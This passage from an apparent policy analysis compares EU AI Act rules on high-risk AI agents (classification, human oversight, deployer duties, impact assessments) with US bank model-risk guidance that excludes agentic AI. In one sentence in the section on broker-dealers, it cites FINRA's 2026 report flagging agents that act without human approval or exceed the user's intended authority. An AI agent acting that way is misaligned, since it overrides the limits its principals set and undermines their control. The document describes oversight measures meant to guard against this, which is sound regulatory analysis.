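Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas. These uses include evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and selecting job applicants. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. The provider determines that purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and must classify the system before selling it.

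The Commission was supposed to explain the high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. It published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

In the draft, the European Commission says that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system falls under Annex III, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also exempt a system from that category. An EU vendor therefore cannot take a hiring tool out of the category by adding a reviewer, whereas a US agency can take one outside the federal rule, under the "principal basis" test, if an official makes the decision independently.

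Suppose a vendor divides its benefits agent into one module that reads payslips, another that compares income with the legal limit, and a third that drafts the decision. The payslip reader might be harmless by itself, but under the draft, the Commission would classify the three as one system because together they influence the decision. The draft expressly extends this principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

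The intended purpose of a general-purpose agent is harder to determine, because vendors often name no particular use. According to the draft, an agent's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them, especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service will not be enough if the advertising promotes them.

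The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could subject providers and deployers of chatbots and agentic systems to the high-risk requirements. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment or public-sector decisions, so they may be unable to disclaim those uses.

The Commission has a strong case against a vendor whose website shows its agent shortlisting job applicants while its terms forbid that use, because the Act includes sales materials in its definition of intended purpose. The case is weaker against a vendor that says nothing about recruitment, because the Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 25 also has a rule for customers who turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, and that rule would apply in far fewer cases if the vendor's silence had already made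 the system high-risk. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point authoritatively.

### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that at least one of four conditions holds. The full text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Act's recitals supply most of these examples:

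- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, such as the wording of a letter that a clerk has written.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating a file.

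An agent that checks housing benefit claims for missing documents and asks for them might well be exempt. The Commission accepts that the degree of human involvement can help show that a task is only preparatory. But if the agent assesses the claim, its task is not preparatory, even if a clerk signs off on the assessment.

The draft reads the exemption narrowly when a preparatory function is part of a larger high-risk system. To qualify, the function must be genuinely separable and must not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. A summary that a clerk relies on would probably fail this test. The US health department's argument that its Palantir system only extracts data would therefore be weaker in the EU.

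The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. If the document-checking agent also estimates which applicants are likely to be hiding income, so that staff can question them first, it is high-risk, however small that feature is and whoever makes the final decision. A vendor that wants to stay outside the high-risk rules has to leave such features out, so the profiling rule limits an agent's scope more firmly than anything in M-25-21.

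Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document the assessment before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database, but the 2026 amendment removed the requirement to include a summary of their reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public cannot, so outsiders will find an EU exemption about as hard to check as a US agency's finding that a use is not high-impact.

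### What the provider must build under Article 14

Under Article 14, the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a benefits agent, they might look like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible feature of a benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A guide to the documents it tends to misread, and an alert when refusals rise sharply |
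| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the evidence before the agent's proposed result |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what the agent's confidence score measures |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to take a claim away from the agent, change the result and withdraw a decision |
| Intervene in the operation, or stop the system safely | A stop button that also deals with unfinished payments and letters |

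The Act requires the system to halt "in a safe state" when someone presses the stop button, which takes more planning for an agent than for most other software. If a supervisor stops a benefits agent halfway through a claim, the agent may already have sent a refusal letter without recording the decision, or ordered a payment without closing the case. A clerk might then pay the claim again. The provider would need to make the agent either finish or undo each step, and give staff a list of the claims the agent left open.

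The second item is the least concrete. A provider can warn staff about automation bias and design the screen to discourage it, but staff who are aware of the bias can still have it. Experiments with overseers can test whether such measures make people catch more errors.

Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the provider has to supply more oversight measures for an agent that does more on its own. An agent that drafts letters might need only a clear display and an edit button, while one that pays claims overnight might also need spending limits and automatic alerts. The provider may build a measure into the product or specify it for the deployer to carry out, for example by instructing a city to check 5% of approvals every week.

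Articles 12 and 13 also support human oversight. Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy and oversight measures. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it functioned. For most systems, however, the Act does not list the events to record, so it is unclear whether a log must include every database query an agent makes.

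A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The log must identify them. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Many of the likely uses are in those fields, so the rule may apply less often than its wording suggests.

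### Approval of each action or effective supervision

Article 14 leaves room for dispute over whether a high-risk agent needs a person's approval before every action or only effective supervision. The case for approval rests on the overseer's power to disregard or override an output "in any particular situation". On this view, the power is worth little unless the overseer can use it before the agent acts. Nobody can override an irrecoverable payment to the wrong person, and a tenant may lose a flat before a clerk reverses a wrong refusal.

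Article 14 is better read as requiring supervision than approval of every output. It requires people to be able to oversee the system while it is in use, and states no general duty to approve its outputs. The five abilities apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. The two-person rule also supports this reading, because legislators would hardly have needed to spell out a confirmation procedure for biometric matches if every output already required confirmation. The rule sets out the whole procedure, including the competence of both people, and does not refer to any existing approval by one person, which makes it harder to argue that it merely adds a second.

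The argument for requiring human approval is still persuasive for actions that are serious and hard to undo. If an agent refuses housing benefit, its provider would struggle to show that a dashboard alone is effective oversight, because a wrong refusal looks like any other on the dashboard. The provider could add an approval step, or hold each refusal for a day so that a clerk has time to stop it. Neither measure would be proportionate when the agent is only asking a claimant for a missing payslip.

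The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers took a similar position in a joint statement of 16 November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Their advice does not change the law. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the person in the loop needs a meaningful role. This is a reason to be wary of approval steps in which a clerk does nothing but click "confirm".

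Official guidance has not resolved the dispute. The May draft covers only classification, and the Commission still has to produce separate guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14. Technical standards could also help, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. But as of October 2026 the EU had published only one for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was among those still in development.

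The list of oversight measures in the Commission's model procurement clauses largely follows Article 14, and the clauses contain no separate terms for agents.

The amended Act names "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for what outside assessment bodies are competent to examine. The list will not affect many of the agents that public bodies and banks buy, because the only Annex III systems it covers are biometric systems. Providers of benefits or credit agents assess their own products. In November the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed AI agents as a possible subject for future advice, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

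### What the deployer must do under Article 26

Article 26 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A junior clerk who needs a manager's permission to overturn the agent probably lacks the authority, while a supervisor responsible for 20,000 claims a month may have the authority but not the support. The Act sets no maximum number of cases per overseer and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

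The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system. If those instructions require a clerk to approve every refusal, a city that switches off the approval step to save time breaches Article 26, even if Article 14 would have allowed the provider to design the agent without that step. The provider's choices about oversight can therefore become legal duties for the deployer. Providers may have reason to write strict instructions to avoid blame for errors, or loose ones to sell labour savings.

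The deployer must monitor the agent's operation. If the deployer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. Because suspension is a duty here, rather than a right as it is for the US agency under GSA's contract clause, it is more important for a city to keep staff who can process claims without the agent.

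The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months could be too short for benefit claims if applicants take longer to appeal. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it otherwise.

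Banks and insurers get some relief from these duties. If EU financial services law already regulates their internal governance, they fulfil the AI Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules, and keep the logs as part of their existing records. They must still assign competent overseers.

Breaching Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so a city may face less financial pressure than a bank.

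### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the impact of a high-risk system listed in Annex III on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty also covers private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what could harm them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. A city that planned to let its agent refuse claims overnight would have to record that, along with the name or role of whoever handles complaints.

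The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but does not have to wait for permission. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon its plan. Like the US impact assessment under M-25-21, the EU assessment mainly requires the buyer to explain its choices, though its results go to an outside authority. If the circumstances change, the deployer must update the assessment.

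Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, but they may reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which organisations often already need for this kind of system. This could save a city work, though data protection assessments do not always examine whether overseers have enough time to catch mistakes.

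### When a buyer becomes the provider

The Act limits an agent mainly through its intended purpose. The provider states that purpose in the instructions, tests the agent against it, and designs oversight for it. The deployer must follow the instructions. The purpose can be broad. A provider may offer an agent that "assesses and decides housing benefit claims", but it must then test and document all of that work. It can reduce the cost of testing and documentation by offering an agent with a narrower purpose.

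Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one, although companies can allocate the duties differently by contract in the case of rebranding.

Suppose a city buys a general-purpose office agent that can read email, search databases and fill in forms. The vendor's instructions, advertising and contract all exclude decisions about public benefits, but a department connects the agent to its claims system and tells it to recommend which applicants should receive housing benefit. The city has changed the agent's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would need technical documentation, a quality management system, a conformity assessment, a CE marking and an entry in the EU database,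 as well as the oversight features that Article 14 requires.

The original vendor normally has to help. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. The city would then have the provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them, so it would do better to buy a benefits agent from a vendor that accepts those duties.

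If the vendor's advertising shows the agent assessing benefit claims, however, the vendor would already be the provider of a high-risk system under the Commission's draft, regardless of its terms of service. The city would be an ordinary deployer. A vendor of general-purpose agents must therefore either exclude high-risk uses consistently, and lose those customers, or meet the high-risk requirements.

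It is less clear whether a city becomes a provider when individual employees go beyond the permitted use. Treating the city as a provider seems excessive if one clerk pastes a claim into the office agent and asks whether the applicant qualifies. But if fifty clerks do so every day with their manager's knowledge, the city has arguably changed the agent's purpose in practice. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. In the meantime, a city could reduce the risk by blocking the agent's access to the claims system, which is safer than relying on a staff policy.

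Article 25 also helps companies that build high-risk agents on another company's model. They and their suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide, and the 2026 amendment made failure to do so punishable by fines. Integrators selling to US agencies had complained that they could not make model developers disclose intermediate steps. In the EU, integrators will have a legal basis for demanding what they need to comply, although trade secrets remain protected and suppliers may dispute what is necessary.

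Who supervises such a product depends on who made it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise the provider if the same company or group developed both the general-purpose model and the agent. There are exceptions, such as AI systems that financial institutions provide. National authorities supervise most other providers, and they also supervise the city as deployer.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

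A person refused a benefit or loan by an agent already has some protection before 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force.

Article 22 still allows an organisation to make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It can therefore fully automate a refusal, as long as the person can have a human review it afterwards.

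Human involvement matters more under the GDPR's rule on decisions based solely on automated processing than in the AI Act's classification. The GDPR rule does not cover a decision that a person really makes. EU data protection authorities have advised that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered a situation in which one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and explained in general terms how it was calculated, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued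 that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because applicants would have to ask the lender for an explanation and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

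A vendor whose agent sends recommendations to banks could be in SCHUFA's position. If bank staff nearly always follow the agent, the vendor cannot rely on a clause stating that the bank always decides. The judgment sets no percentage, so it is hard to tell how the Court would treat a recommendation that staff follow in, say, 70% of cases.

The judgment applies less directly when a bank runs the agent itself, because the bank then does the calculation and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. The main question is then whether the loan officer who signs the refusal has really assessed the application. A bank that could show only a signature would have a weak case, as would a US agency in the same position under OPM's test for hiring.

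Article 22 of the GDPR may become more permissive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package of changes to EU data law, separate from the AI Act amendment. The proposal would let a company rely on the contract ground even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a lender with loan officers available may be unable to rely on that ground, because automation could be judged convenient but not necessary. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention. The existing wording applies until the Parliament and Council adopt such a change.

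### A credit-assessment agent

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 personal loan applications a month. Its AI agent collects each applicant's bank statements, orders a credit report, works out what the applicant can afford and produces a score. It approves 1,200 applications and pays out the money, refuses 500, and sends 300 to loan officers.

The agent is high-risk because its purpose is to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. It also profiles them, so no Article 6(3) exemption applies, and it would still be high-risk if loan officers decided all 2,000 cases. An agent that assessed only companies would fall outside this category. The Commission's draft is confusing about sole traders. It describes them as natural persons even in their commercial activity, but it also gives an example in which scoring the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone does not count as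 evaluating a natural person.

AI for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit category, though DLA Piper asks how far that exemption goes. A separate tool that only flags forged payslips for investigators should qualify for the exemption. If the agent also used those flags to lower an applicant's credit score, the Commission's approach of assessing linked components together would probably make the tool part of the high-risk system.

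If the vendor first sells the agent in January 2028, the agent must comply with Article 14 from the start. The vendor would need to show officers the figures behind each score, let them reverse a refusal, and design the stop button so that an interrupted application does not lead to two payments. If the vendor first sells the agent in mid-2027, the high-risk rules will not apply unless the agent's design later changes significantly.

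A bank that uses an AI agent to assess people's credit applications must tell applicants that it does so. It must also assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights, even though it is a private company. It needs overseers who can halt the agent without the sales department's approval. Its existing governance rules can cover the duty to monitor the agent.

None of this clearly requires an officer to approve each loan. For the 1,200 approvals, the bank could probably rely on a daily lending limit, checks on a sample and an alert when approvals rise unexpectedly. It would still need a ground under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a loan contract has legal effects too. The checks should include borrowers who later miss payments, since a loan that someone cannot afford may do more harm than a refusal.

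The bank's officers could decide each of the 500 refusals from the documents. At 15 minutes each, this would take 125 hours a month, a little less than one full-time job. The refusals would then not be solely automated, provided that the officers had the time and authority to disagree with the agent.

Alternatively, the bank could let the agent refuse applicants by itself, relying on their explicit consent or on the contract ground, and offer a human review to anyone who asks. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. If one refused applicant in ten asked for a review, the officers would have 50 cases and about 12 hours of work. The other 450 applicants would get no review unless the bank sampled their cases,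 and some might have been refused by mistake.

The bank has less freedom to use the agent for a different purpose. If it used the agent to screen applicants for jobs in its branches, it would change the purpose for which the vendor had tested the agent. That would normally be a substantial modification, and the bank would become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

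## US bank guidance on model risk and its exclusion of agents

A US bank that ran the same loan agent would not have to meet any requirement like Article 14. For fifteen years, American bank supervisors have covered such systems under model risk management, a bank's procedures for testing, approving, monitoring and limiting the models it relies on. Three federal supervisors issue the guidance on this: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 they rewrote it and excluded AI agents.

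### How a bank manages one credit model

A bank with $80 billion in assets might build a statistical model to estimate how likely a personal-loan applicant is to default within two years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the steps of good practice for such a model.

The bank lists the model in its inventory, which holds enough information about each model to understand its risks. Developers first state the model's purpose clearly, here "estimating two-year default on personal loans to salaried applicants", and choose data and tests that suit it. They test the model on loans they did not use to build it, including some from a later period.

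Validation then checks whether the model works as expected and where its limits are. One part examines the design, including the assumptions and the choice of data. Another, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 4% of 5,000 borrowers would default and 210 (4.2%) did, its prediction was close. But if it also predicted 4% for 400 self-employed borrowers and 36 (9%) defaulted, the bank should not use it for them. The bank could use the model only for salaried applicants and send the others to a loan officer.

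The sales department may resist that limit because it slows lending. The guidance therefore calls for "effective challenge" by objective experts who have the knowledge and independence to criticise a model and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

After launch, the bank monitors the model. It might decide in advance to investigate if defaults exceed the prediction by a quarter. If factory closures then raised defaults from the predicted 4% to 5.2%, staff would investigate and recalibrate the model. If the bank later wanted to use the model to score small businesses, good practice would be to consider further analysis of the new use and to review the existing controls.

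None of these steps requires a person to review the model's decision on each applicant. Staff approve the model and its limits, and the model may then refuse thousands of people without anyone reading their applications. Model risk management restricts what a model is used for much more than how independently it works.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC first set out this approach together in April 2011, in guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but the difference was not always clear in practice. The Government Accountability Office treated it as a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. In 2025 the OCC clarified in a bulletin that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models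 every year.

Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, complained that the framework predated generative AI, caused "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and hurt banks' ability to innovate (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

On 17 April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Banks therefore lost the more specific advice on two tasks in which agents could do much of the work.

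The supervisors expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or activities outside traditional community banking.

They also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", which includes the formal findings in which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. This repeats the position regulators took on guidance in general in 2021. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". An examiner could not criticise the $80 billion bank simply for skipping a validation, but could act if unvalidated models had led it into reckless lending.

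In footnote 3, the supervisors write that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "not within the scope of this guidance". Other AI models remain in scope. The supervisors say a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover.

The guidance does not define agentic AI, and many products will combine agents with the statistical models it covers. A loan agent might use a language model to read payslips, pass the income to the bank's statistical model, and use that model's score to approve or refuse the loan. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the agent around it. Yet the supervisors count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. If the agent reads a monthly income of $3,400 as $8,400, a sound model will produce a wrong score. Anyone validating the score properly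 would therefore have to check how often the agent misreads payslips.

The footnote changes little for some agents. The guidance defines a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates", so it probably wouldn't have covered an agent that only drafts letters to customers, even without the footnote.

### The request for information

The OCC wrote in the April bulletin that the three supervisors planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to collect views before they decide whether to act, and the requests themselves impose no rules.

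The request was still only a plan in June, according to The Daily Record (2026), and in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). It does not appear to have been published by early December, so there are no official questions or answers from banks yet.

In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the White House that it wanted "tactical, common-sense enhancements" to existing policy rather than an overhaul. It asked regulators to clarify how their guidance on models and on outside suppliers applies to AI. In March 2026 two other trade groups called for voluntary guidance on agents (*ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). One of them, the American Bankers Association, later encouraged US regulators to draw on the sound practices for AI proposed by the Financial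 Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation.

These groups want guidance that does not bind their members. Voluntary guidance suits a bank because it can cite the guidance when an examiner questions its agent, but cannot be punished for departing from it.

### What OCC examiners may ask about agents

The OCC has since filled part of the gap for its own examiners. On 4 November 2026, its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for assessing banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term covers quite ordinary software. The OCC (2026) notes in the framework that it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

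The main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. Higher-stakes uses may call for less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. Technical sophistication matters less than these consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorised to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

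According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document the following before it deploys an agent:

- what the agent is and is not designed to do
- who or what may invoke it
- which data and systems it may access
- which actions it could take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

This is a fuller description of an agent's scope than M-25-21 or GSA's contract clause calls for. The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person approves an output or action before the bank uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice between them may depend on the consequences, whether staff can reverse the action, the agent's autonomy and the volume of work.

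The framework uses permissive language, with "may" throughout. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and that the document creates no enforceable standards. But examiners may use it to decide what to look into, so a bank that expects questions about an agent's permitted actions has good reason to write the answers down.

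State examiners will question many smaller banks about their AI. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own list of questions, documents and risk tiers for AI in September. A bank far below the $30 billion threshold may therefore have to explain its agent to an examiner, even though the federal model guidance was not written with banks that small in mind.

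### What still binds a bank that uses agents

Several older rules apply regardless of the technology a bank uses. Only some of them require a person to do anything, and none requires a person to approve each action an agent takes.

| Rule | Does it require a person? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsafe or unsound practices | No | Enough control to keep the bank out of serious trouble |
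| Guidance on third-party risk (not binding) | No | Checks on the vendor, suitable contract terms, monitoring and a way to end the contract |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | No | Specific reasons for refusing credit |
| Bank Secrecy Act | Yes, a compliance officer, but not a reviewer for each alert | Internal controls, training, independent testing and reports of suspicious activity |
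| Supervision rules for broker-dealers | Yes, qualified supervisors, who must approve certain items | Written procedures and records |

The ban on unsafe or unsound practices gives supervisors their broadest power over agents, but they have narrowed how they use it. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that focus criticism and enforcement on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The OCC may still act against a large or complex bank over practices it would tolerate at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

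A test based on financial risk gives little protection to customers whom an agent treats unfairly. If a loan agent wrongly refuses 500 creditworthy people a month, the bank loses some interest income but is in no danger. Even if the agent lost $1 million a month on loans it should have refused, the annual loss of $12 million might not be material for the $80 billion bank.

The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap new limits on bank examiners because the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

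Many banks will buy their agents from suppliers, and the supervisors' third-party guidance covers such relationships from planning and due diligence to termination. Under the April model guidance, banks should also validate and monitor vendors' models, even if the vendor withholds its code. That advice does not cover agents, but a bank would struggle to show due diligence on an agent it had never tested.

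The rules on credit refusals may affect an agent's design more than a duty of human review would. A lender must tell a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them, and under Regulation B, saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A language model can easily write "insufficient income for the amount requested", but that may not be why it refused the application. The bank would be more likely to comply if the agent only collected the documents and a statistical model with known factors made the decision, because staff could then trace each stated reason to the factors that lowered the score. Having a loan officer sign the agent's letter without knowing the real reason would not make the letter compliant.

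Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and often belong to the same groups as banks, come closest to having rules on approval. FINRA, their self-regulatory body, requires them to appoint qualified supervisors, who must generally approve advertising and other mass communications to retail customers before use. If an agent writes an email promoting a fund to 5,000 retail clients, a supervisor therefore usually has to approve it before it is sent. General market commentary that makes no recommendation is usually exempt.

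FINRA also discussed agents directly in its 2026 oversight report, where it flagged agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" and agents that exceed the user's intended authority. It suggested human-in-the-loop protocols, limits on agents' behaviour, and logs of prompts and outputs. FINRA's annual reports describe risks and practices, while the binding duties are in its rules. Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*, which quotes the report, therefore overstates these suggestions by calling them "an infrastructure specification written by a regulator". Diagrid sells such infrastructure.

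### Does validation favour narrow agents?

Validation requires a bank to test a model for a stated purpose, and a narrow purpose is easier to test. A bank can give a document-checking agent 1,000 old loan files, compare its findings with the known gaps and report an error rate. RiskTemplate's *Agentic AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent with a much broader purpose. It spots warning signs in a commercial loan portfolio, changes the client's credit limit, emails revised terms and updates the bank's core system, all before anyone reviews the decision. The bank would have to test the agent's credit judgment, its emails, its system updates and how an early mistake affects the later steps.

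The number of possible paths grows quickly as an agent takes more steps and has more actions to choose from. If it chooses between two actions at each of three steps, there are eight paths, and a bank can test them all. If it chooses among five actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly 10 million (5<sup>10</sup>).

However, a bank can judge a broad agent by its results without testing every path, for instance by counting how many of 1,000 simulated clients get the right credit limit. This will miss rare failures, but so will testing a conventional model on a sample of loans.

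The April guidance also calls for more rigorous validation and oversight of models that affect large portfolios or serve an important purpose, such as managing the bank's financial risk. An agent that only refuses loans would therefore deserve more testing than an office assistant that can search, summarise and draft on any subject, even though the loan agent's scope is much narrower. The guidance accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, with suitable controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. A bank that voluntarily applied these principles to agents would have much more reason to keep them narrow where the consequences are serious than elsewhere.

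Another reason for narrow scope is that agents are hard to supervise in real time, and a bank that cannot watch each action can still restrict which actions an agent can take. According to GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, the FSB's consultation report recognises that people cannot monitor every decision as the number of agents grows and that some of the agents' errors may be impossible to remedy.

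JPMorgan Chase gave the FSB a list of practices that includes constraining what agents do, giving them the least access they need, setting boundaries at which riskier actions go to a person, and building circuit breakers and human overrides. But the bank presented these controls as preparation for more advanced future agents. A large bank may later use such limits to justify giving agents more autonomy.

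### Whether the exclusion frees banks or makes them cautious

On paper, the exclusion gives banks more freedom, and some officials want them to use it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). She also favours lighter regulation of low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

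Others think banks would be unwise to read the footnote as permission. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the supervisors left agents out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because banks can do without governance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. A bank that builds an agent now cannot be sure what an examiner will think of it in two years. Under SR 11-7, it could at least show that it had followed the supervisors' own method.

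In June, supervisors were discussing AI with banks in writing and in conversation but were "not yet being prescriptive", according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Much of this concern seems to be about financial stability and powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos, so it is only weak evidence that banks are under pressure to add approval steps to a loan agent.

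State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal supervisors, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. A stricter law may follow, which gives banks another reason to avoid designs they would then have to rebuild.

Banks' actions would be better evidence, but reliable figures are scarce. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were already testing customer-facing agents in late 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by RiskTemplate, but they are British banks and the US exclusion does not cover their home market. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition or way to measure the return. One bank could count a chatbot with a search function as an agent, while another might count only software that moves money.

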